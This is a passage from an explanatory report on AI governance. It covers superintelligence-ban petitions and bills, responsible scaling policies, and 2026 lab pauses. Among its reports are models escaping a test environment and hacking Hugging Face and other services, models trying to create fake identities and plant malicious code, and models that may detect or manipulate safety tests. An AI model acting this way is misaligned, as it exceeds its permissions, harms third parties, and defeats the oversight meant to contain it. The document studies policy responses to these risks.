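Yudkowsky also disagreed with FLI about tactics. He thought a demand this large could succeed only if policymakers understood that taking the politically easy course would kill their own children, so there was no point in softening it. FLI had made a request modest enough for thousands of prominent people to sign. Neither approach had stopped a training run by 2025, when FLI asked for much more.

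### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

FLI released its second text on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement is a single sentence of 30 words. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and want it to last until two conditions hold:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
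2. "strong public buy-in"

Set against the 2023 letter clause by clause, it is broader in time and vaguer in almost everything else.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | AI labs, or governments if the labs do not act quickly | Not specified |
| What must stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
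| For how long | At least six months | Until both conditions hold |
| Standard of safety | Safe beyond a reasonable doubt, under rules that outside experts audit | Broad scientific consensus |
| The public's part | Unelected technology leaders should not decide | Strong public support before the ban ends |
| Other requests | Regulators, chip tracking, watermarks, audits, liability, research money, help with economic disruption | None |

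In 2023 FLI asked AI labs to put off training their next generation of models. In 2025 it asked for a ban on superintelligence, which does not exist, so people could sign the statement and still welcome new chatbots. This probably helps explain why so many different people signed.

The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported more than 1,000 experts and public figures in the first wave of signatories. FLI's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, dated after the launch), names many of them. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did five Nobel laureates. So did Steve Bannon, a former advisor to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security advisor. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, along with evangelical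 leaders, an advisor to the pope on AI, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry. FLI published an opinion poll at the same time to show that the public agreed.

Signatories of the 2025 statement disagree about whether it calls for a ban. Russell, who had also advised on the 2023 letter, says in the announcement that the statement "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He describes it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasts it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The text supports both readings, because a rule against building superintelligence until it is safe would work like a license if safety is close and like a ban if safety is decades away.

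### What the sentence leaves open

The statement can be criticized for naming no definition, no enforcer and no mechanism.

FLI supplied definitions alongside the sentence, but they differ. Hardin's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that could outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The text accompanying the statement, as The Decoder summarizes it, concerns systems that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task. An AI that beat every human at two-thirds of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would meet the first definition but not the second. Someone could quite plausibly build such a system soon, so a regulator would have to choose between the definitions.

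The two conditions are no easier to apply. Someone would have to decide which scientists count towards a consensus, how many may dissent, and which public has to give its support. Americans might agree to something that most of the world had never voted on. Scientists may also be unable to agree that superintelligence will be safe without studying something close to it, which the prohibition is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues' conditions for lifting their ban have the same problem.

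Russell's remark is one reply to the charge of vagueness, since any safety regulator has to turn a general duty into detailed rules, and a petition can leave that to the regulator. FLI went into more detail a year later, though not in answer to these critics. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urged every country to adopt four measures:

- Companies would need a license before developing a system and another before releasing it, and would have to guarantee that it was controllable and safe.
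- Companies would be liable for harm, and their executives could face criminal charges if it was serious.
- Work on the most dangerous capabilities would halt, above all recursive self-improvement.
- Countries would shut companies out of their markets if they could not meet basic safety requirements.

Most of this is licensing, which is close to Russell's reading. Only the third measure is a prohibition, and it covers a method of building superintelligence more than superintelligence itself. By then FLI's president was asking for something that looked rather different from MIRI's treaty, though the two organizations describe the goal in much the same language.

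It was reasonable for the petition not to say how a ban would be enforced, since Bannon and Rice would be unlikely to agree on who should run an international inspectorate. The omission also makes the signatures weak evidence about policy. The 134,000 people who signed want superintelligence prohibited for now, but their signatures don't show how many would accept inspectors in data centers, limits on what scientists may publish, or airstrikes.

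### What MIRI adds to the statement

MIRI and the signatories agree that a prohibition should start without waiting for a disaster and last until experts think superintelligence can be made safely. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as an example of how the statement's prohibition might work in practice, adding compute limits, research limits and enforcement. The compute limits give inspectors something to measure, which the statement's phrase "development of superintelligence" does not. The statement does not suggest restricting research or using force against countries outside the agreement, and many of the scientists who signed it might well object to both.

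The 30-word statement is firmer than the fifteen-article treaty in one respect. Its demand includes the conditions for ending the ban, whereas MIRI's drafters offer theirs only as advice. The statement's second condition, public support, is also not among the main conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest.

### From statement to statute

Two bills from September 2026 would make the idea national law. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban, wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Sanders is the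 first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

| | British bill (ControlAI's draft) | American bill (sponsors' summaries and press reports) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the state | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
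| Other AI it restricts | AI that gains certain dangerous skills, and automated AI research | AI with certain "precursor characteristics", and all advanced AI until safety rules exist |
| Heaviest penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Heaviest penalty for a company | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines if the offense continues | The "corporate death penalty" |
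| Duty abroad | Ministers must seek a treaty banning superintelligence | US policy must be to pursue agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls |
| When the ban ends | No end date | Permanent |

As written, both bills go further than the statement because neither includes its two conditions for lifting the prohibition. Parliament or Congress could still repeal its own law, but the bills set no conditions for doing so.

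### How the British bill would work

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the harm a system could do rather than by its intelligence. It covers any AI system that could seriously harm the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would therefore cover a system with narrow talents that could cripple the police and the army, but not a brilliant system that could not get past them. The advantage of this definition is that it ties the crime to the danger. Unfortunately, nobody could safely test whether a system meets it, and by the time the evidence was clear, the system might already have disabled the police who would need to collect it.

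The draft therefore also covers three kinds of precursor:

- *Resources*, which at first means computing power. Ministers would designate the main suppliers, who would have to record who used their computing power, how much and (if they knew) for what purpose. Any supplier would have to report a suspected crime.
- *Skills*. The draft lists hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, where a system can do these things without meaningful human control. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding behavior that builds such skills.
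- *Accelerants*, which at first means automated AI research. Intentionally working toward it would be a crime in itself, with the same penalties as building superintelligence.

A developer could also commit the main offense through recklessness. Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be much better at hacking autonomously. The court would presume that the company had run a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. If skipping required precautions had contributed to that risk, the court could find the company reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary. A company that set out to do the forbidden work could not use compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defense. Inspectors could make surprise visits and test models without the company watching, and ministers could order work to stop for up to six months at a time even if nobody had broken the law.

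MIRI limits the computation used to train a model, while ControlAI's draft has no FLOP limit and punishes developers largely for what the finished model can do. ControlAI's approach spares harmless large models, but in many cases a prosecutor would learn of the crime only after the dangerous model existed. The rules on training data and the ban on automated research are supposed to catch the problem earlier.

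The ban on automated research has a significant gap, because an AI system counts as acting on its own only if no person specified or approved its research goals, designs or methods before each important stage. A company could let AI do nearly all of the work and have a manager approve each stage. Anthropic's current AI-assisted research, which still involves people, might well be legal under such a rule, though the offense of improving dangerous skills could cover some of it.

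The law would apply only to work done in substantial part in the United Kingdom. It would affect Google DeepMind, which is based there, but would not cover a lab that moved all its work abroad. ControlAI proposes to address this gap through a treaty. Ministers would have a legal duty to seek one that includes verification, and to hold an international meeting of ministers on the subject twice a year.

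The bill is unlikely to become law. On the day it was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it, though ministers were looking at narrower measures on national security. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a bulletin from the law firm Pinsent Masons. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often propose them to draw attention to an issue.

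### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI has been building support in Parliament for some time. Lord Hunt, a former minister, had already cited the 2025 statement and ControlAI when he called for an international moratorium led by Britain. He argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain had helped negotiate the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons and could do so again. Before the bill, Sobel had proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centers in an emergency (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). More than ten members of Parliament backed it.

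Milder requests have wider support. Sobel writes that he is one of over 125 parliamentarians who back ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that just over 70 parliamentarians publicly urged the prime minister to adopt the ban. They did this three days after Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

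Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, rejects pacing for the same reason Yudkowsky rejected the 2023 pause. He argues that developing superintelligence more slowly does nothing to reduce the danger once it exists. This is too strong, because more time helps if researchers use it to make progress on alignment. MIRI's own case for a long halt depends on their doing so. Miotti's plan for other countries is looser than MIRI's. He wants a coalition of strong states to ban superintelligence at home and to stop everyone else through bilateral agreements, deterrence and the West's control over the chip supply. He rejects a global regulator. China would presumably find it harder to accept a coalition that controls its chips than a treaty in which it has a veto.

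### How the American bill would work

The American bill's definition of superintelligence changed in the three weeks between the bill's announcement and its release. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many existing models match people at a broad range of tasks, so this might have outlawed products already on sale. By 23 September, the sponsors' release, as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The new wording is narrower but still doesn't specify which humans the AI must outperform. An AI that is better than the average person in most fields is much closer than one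 that is better than the best specialist in each.

The second half of the definition is close to MIRI's. It covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Because it is impossible to test for this ability, MIRI would cap compute, while Sanders and Casar would ban systems that show warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these "precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The deception criterion could be very broad. Current models already deceive users occasionally, so a court that read the phrase literally might find most of them illegal.

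The bill also revives the 2023 letter's idea of a pause. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, with no fixed length. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The 2023 letter proposed a minimum length for its pause but had no way to compel anyone, while the bill includes prison terms.

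Sanders and Casar justify the pause partly by citing AI companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had each promised to stop or delay development if they could not keep their models safe. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. AI company employees, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times.

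Casar acknowledges the main objection, that some people, including in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would tell the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would begin whether or not one was reached. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, the United States could lose its lead if the pause lasted much more than six months. The country that overtook it would not be under a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". ControlAI has circulated a narrower American draft, which would ban superintelligence without restricting other AI development.

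The Los Angeles Times considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar was still promoting the bill on 30 November, after Amodei published his second essay on pacing. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Casar's reply that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again.

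## If-then commitments

The promises that Sanders and Casar quoted from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are if-then commitments. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and must adopt specified safeguards or stop if the capability appears. This places little burden on a company until a test comes back positive, which helps explain why companies that didn't want a ban agreed to it. The promises came under strain in 2026. In February, Anthropic rewrote its own so that it no longer has to stop if careless rivals continue, and in the summer OpenAI halted some of its work after its models attacked outside companies.

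### What a company promises

One early statement of the idea is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which the nonprofit published under its earlier name, ARC Evals. In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on. METR wanted developers to settle five things:

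- *Limits*: which test results would mean that it is unsafe to continue.
- *Protections*: which safeguards the developer needs to contain the risk.
- *Evaluation*: how it will catch early warning signs promptly.
- *Response*: whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and it cannot improve its protections quickly.
- *Accountability*: how outsiders can check that it keeps its word, and how it will avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

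Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea and later joined Anthropic, described it more generally in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He treated the company policies as prototypes for rules that regulators could one day enforce.

By then three leading companies had detailed policies, which differed in how firmly they tied safeguards to capabilities. Anthropic listed the safeguards it would need at each level. OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further. Google DeepMind named critical capability levels but, as Karnofsky notes, decided case by case which safeguards to apply. In 2024, sixteen companies also pledged to publish frameworks of this kind and, in the extreme, "not to develop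 or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds.

### A bioweapons threshold, from test to decision

Karnofsky gives the example of biological and chemical weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and fewer still want to. A model that could advise as well as a human expert would greatly increase the number of people who could make one.

The company must first specify the dangerous capability it is looking for. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep knowledge of the subject. The model crosses the "tripwire" if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If it does, the company may release the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The company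 must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them, because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A company that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

The direct test would be to give novices a laboratory and the model, and see whether they make a weapon more often than novices without the model. Nobody can run that test, so testers use substitutes. They might have volunteers do similar laboratory work on a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive. They might let volunteers consult a human expert by chat, to learn where expert help matters most, and then check whether a model gives similar answers. Most often they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. These easier tests are better at ruling out a danger than confirming it, because a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be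 much help to a terrorist, but one that does well may still be poor at guiding someone through months of practical work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows how a company used such tests to reach a decision. Its threshold, which was close to Karnofsky's, was the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

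1. Staff would test a model fully if it was notably more capable than the last one they had tested fully. This meant at least four times the effective compute (FLOP adjusted for better algorithms), or six months' worth of better techniques for getting results out of a model.
2. They would test versions without safety training, using the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker might have, and make an informal forecast of how much further the model might improve.
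3. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer would read the results and decide whether the model was safely below the threshold. If the company could not show that it was, it would act as though the model had crossed it.
4. The company would then need its "ASL-3" safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from most thieves, though not from the most capable states. The same two people would decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and tell the board before going ahead.
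5. If the safeguards were not ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave equal protection. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was in place.

The burden of proof in the third step turned out to matter. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to some models in May 2025. By February 2026, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, according to the announcement of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it had no strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In unclear cases like this, Anthropic applied the safeguards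 anyway.

### The case for waiting for a trigger

The first advantage of if-then commitments is that a company whose models never become dangerous has to do little more than run some tests. Under MIRI's ban, people would go without more capable general models from the first day, whether or not those models would have been dangerous. Useful work also need not end when a model reaches a trigger. METR expects the ability to help with bioweapons to arrive alongside the ability to help with medical research, and a developer with good enough safeguards could keep offering help with medical research.

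People who disagree about the risk can also accept the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models next year thinks it will soon bring strict safeguards, while someone who thinks they will never come expects it to require only testing. *The current state of RSPs* points out that they only have to agree on how to respond to particular warning signs. This goes further than the agreement behind the 2025 superintelligence statement, whose signatories share a goal but have not agreed on what anyone should do to reach it. Such a commitment works only if the warning sign is clear when it comes. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own doubts about the biology results left it with a weak case.

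The commitments were also supposed to give regulators something tested to copy. Karnofsky expected companies to spend a year or two trying out tests and safeguards, with standards and outside audits to follow. He thought governments could begin writing regulations perhaps two years after he wrote. This has partly happened. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws have begun to require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but they do not require developers to stop at a threshold.

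Neither original statement presents voluntary promises as sufficient. Karnofsky warned that nobody should expect such promises to stop companies from racing toward large profits. In October 2023 METR reworded its page after some readers worried that it might imply a preference for conditional pauses over an immediate, global and reliable one. METR's staff held various views on pauses. Some defenders of if-then commitments might well accept MIRI's ban if they thought governments could achieve it.

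### Whether the trigger comes in time

Scher and colleagues' objection to waiting is especially strong here, because a test finds a dangerous capability only after someone has built a system with it. For bioweapons that is usually early enough, since the company can secure the weights, but a superintelligence might escape. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* supports if-then commitments, and one critic responded by calling this approach a plan to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop".

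The test may also miss the capability. Karnofsky acknowledges that a seemingly harmless model may do much better with different prompts, further training or more tools. By 2026, Anthropic was warning in version 3.0 that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

How much a missed warning matters depends on what follows it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model is dangerous, and that the test misses one dangerous model in ten. A company that halts without testing pays for a halt every time. A company with an if-then commitment halts only when the test finds something, which happens 9% of the time, so it saves the cost of a halt in 91 cases out of 100. In one case out of 100, it misses the danger and suffers the catastrophe. The commitment is therefore the better choice as long as the catastrophe is less than 91 times as bad as a halt. The same sum for other tests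 gives:

| Share of dangerous models the test misses | The commitment is better if the catastrophe is less than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19 times as bad as a halt |
| 10% | 91 times as bad |
| 1% | 901 times as bad |

These numbers are arbitrary, and the calculation generously assumes no false alarms and a company that keeps its promise. But they suggest why the two camps talk past each other. For an accident that society could recover from, a fairly good test is enough. Human extinction is surely more than 901 times as bad as delaying one generation of models, so even a test that misses only 1% of dangerous models would not be good enough. Whether a test is good enough also depends on how near the danger is. If the chance that the next model is dangerous were 0.1% instead of 10%, the figure in the middle row would rise to about 10,000. An if-then commitment could therefore have been sensible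 in 2023 and become reckless a few years later, even if nobody changed their mind about how bad extinction would be.

Defenders reply that a company can set the trigger early. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when a model is approaching the dangerous capability. METR says that if AI could cause human extinction, or automate AI research and so bring that danger on quickly, the necessary protections might depend on major scientific advances, and a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely until they arrive. If the trigger were early enough, that commitment would come close to MIRI's ban for the company that adopted it. But Karnofsky grants that the framework probably cannot be cautious enough for someone who thinks the risk is huge and imminent.

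Buffers have also been hard to maintain. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced it with informal forecasts because, according to the changelog in version 2.2, the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped using "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a threshold for stricter safeguards. This was METR's second example of a dangerous capability, and it means that a model can acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Anthropic decided that the level it originally had in mind did not need stricter safeguards, and that reaching the threshold should lead to more testing instead.

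*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a broader version of this complaint. A cautious person in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI ever appeared deceptive or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and nobody paused. The comparison is a little unfair, because it is easy to pick triggers in hindsight, and a warning sign can turn out to be less alarming when it appears than it seemed in advance. Anthropic may well have been right about replication. Still, a company that writes its own threshold can move it when a model gets near, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company did so because of new evidence or because it was unwilling to keep its commitment.

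### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with narrower promises that depend on what competitors do.

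| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To follow its own safety plans whatever others do, and to recommend stricter measures that it "cannot commit to following" alone |
| When training has to wait | If a model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clearly leads, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures |
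| When it may resume | When the security is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient | When Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk or, in the second case, matches its rivals' safety; a leader may also resume once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, while admitting the danger and pressing the US government to act | No commitment to delay |
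| Reports | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it releases a model | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The new promises to delay don't cover the most likely case, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor careful rivals, so it would have no duty to wait. This is the collective-action problem from the two-company example, and Anthropic now says it will not solve it alone. The second promise resembles Hassabis's and Amodei's offers to slow down if others would. It could help once every other company is careful, but if all of them adopted the same clause, each could keep waiting for the others to become careful first.

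The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, because a footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. METR and Karnofsky had both suggested escape clauses like this, although METR wanted a developer to exhaust its other options first and then say plainly that its own work was no longer safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Karnofsky expects some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise them. The February change was mostly to the default, which went from stopping unless Anthropic invoked an exception to continuing unless one of two conditions applies.

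The company gives three reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, as the biology tests showed.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to build the safeguards that the higher levels would call for. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concludes that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

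These rest on the argument that if careful developers stop and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will lead the field, and the careful ones will lose their chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said in version 3.0 that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

The third reason is an odd one for dropping a pause, because a promise to stop if adequate safeguards are missing matters most when nobody knows how to build them. METR had proposed an indefinite pause for that situation. Ambiguity doesn't justify the change either, since the old policy treated doubtful models as dangerous. The argument about rivals is much better, since stopping alone was not worthwhile at a 10% risk in the two-company example. But it is at least as strong an argument for MIRI's view that states have to act as for Anthropic's decision to carry on.

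Anthropic's policy did have some benefits. The company says that having to meet the ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. It also considered defining the higher levels so they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This is the company's own assessment, though the filters and the other frameworks do exist.

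Later versions soften the change slightly. In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases, and in July it wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases. The company has also had to keep redefining the threshold for automated AI research, at which a model counts as "highly capable" and the promises to delay take effect.

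In 2025 Anthropic set the corresponding threshold at two years of progress in one year, measured against the rate from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that over that period the computing used in training grew about 4.2× a year, better algorithms added 2.8×, and improvements after training added 3×, which multiply to about 35× a year. Two years at that rate is 35², or about 1,200×, which the company rounded to 1,000×. By July 2026 a model could cross the threshold in either of two ways. It might be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Or AI capabilities in general might advance at twice the fastest rate that Anthropic had seen, without much help from AI, over several generations of models, if automated research was plausibly a large part of the reason and progress seemed likely to accelerate further. Even if AI made progress much faster than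 it would otherwise have been, the threshold would not be met if the overall pace was steady or slowing. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR's finding of October 2026 shows how difficult it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's threshold is twice the earlier rate of progress, and METR estimated 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic might choose a different measure, but based on METR's test scores, nobody could say whether the model had crossed the threshold. If it clearly had, Anthropic would have to apply the safeguards in its own plan, such as logging all important AI development and having outsiders review its risk report, but it would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead or if its rivals were careful too.

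### OpenAI's halts in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped several kinds of work over the next few weeks. The table shows where that work stood on 18 August, when the company described what it had done.

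| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| Running its most advanced models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | It restored a limited, more secure way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each use separately | The July attack |
| Many research tasks involving cybersecurity or Astra, its next major model | Until each meets a tougher security standard | Its assessment of Astra's hacking ability |
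| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The attack, and early evidence about Astra |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 18 August, pending more evidence of alignment | The attack, and early evidence about Astra |

The first halt was simply a response to an accident. OpenAI writes that it came immediately after the attack, and that the new security standards caused great cost and delay to its research. The company told reporters about the work on Astra in early August, after assessing how capable the model might be at hacking, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. In this case a threshold written in advance did play a part, because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework,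 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold, as a buffer is meant to ensure.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the threshold would have achieved without the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face incident set off a broader change in how AI labs thought about building larger models safely. The order of events favors MIRI's objection, because OpenAI announced the halt based on Astra's abilities only after its models had broken into other companies' systems. But the attack was a warning that everyone survived, and OpenAI did respond to it. Defenders of if-then commitments generally expect to learn from incidents like this one, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think the first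 serious failure of a superintelligence would leave no chance to learn from it.

The attack also exposed a gap in if-then commitments. They are typically triggered by a model's capabilities, such as being able to help a novice build a weapon, but the problem in July was what OpenAI's models did without permission in a test environment that failed to contain them. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes during internal testing, and that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorized actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in cybersecurity tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and they included attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's new policy does cover misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets. It requires a developer to argue that such systems will not commit sabotage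 that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This commitment addresses behavior, but it depends on tests that a capable model might learn to recognize.

OpenAI's halts, which were real and apparently expensive, show that a leading company will voluntarily stop some of its work for at least a few weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay in November, which Amodei presented as part of his case for pacing, is further evidence of this. But OpenAI was waiting for things its engineers knew how to build or measure, such as tighter test environments, wider monitoring and results from smaller training runs. METR's indefinite pause is for dangers that nobody yet knows how to guard against. No company has had to decide whether to stop for that reason, and Anthropic replaced its general promise to do so with narrower ones before it had to decide.

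## Slowing development by law

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for pacing, or slowing development without stopping it, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, unless someone can switch the engine off. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eth in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, along with another commenter who had no idea how to measure the speed limit. By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had each suggested a way to measure it.

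### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei took up the phrase in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In his version, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He was worried partly by the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

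In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down because he did not know how anyone would use the extra time. The models of that year could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

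The comparison with bacteria is a problem for Amodei too, because today's models may be too weak for researchers to learn much about superintelligence from them. MIRI's ban has the same problem.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step by itself.
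2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so governments would have to help.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

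### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would make much of this compulsory in the United States. Common Dreams summarizes its five principles:

- *Risk assessment.* Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- *Testing and auditing.* Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any that it considered unsafe.
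- *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* A company would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- *Pacing by safety thresholds.* Companies would have to meet mandatory safety standards before making their models more capable.

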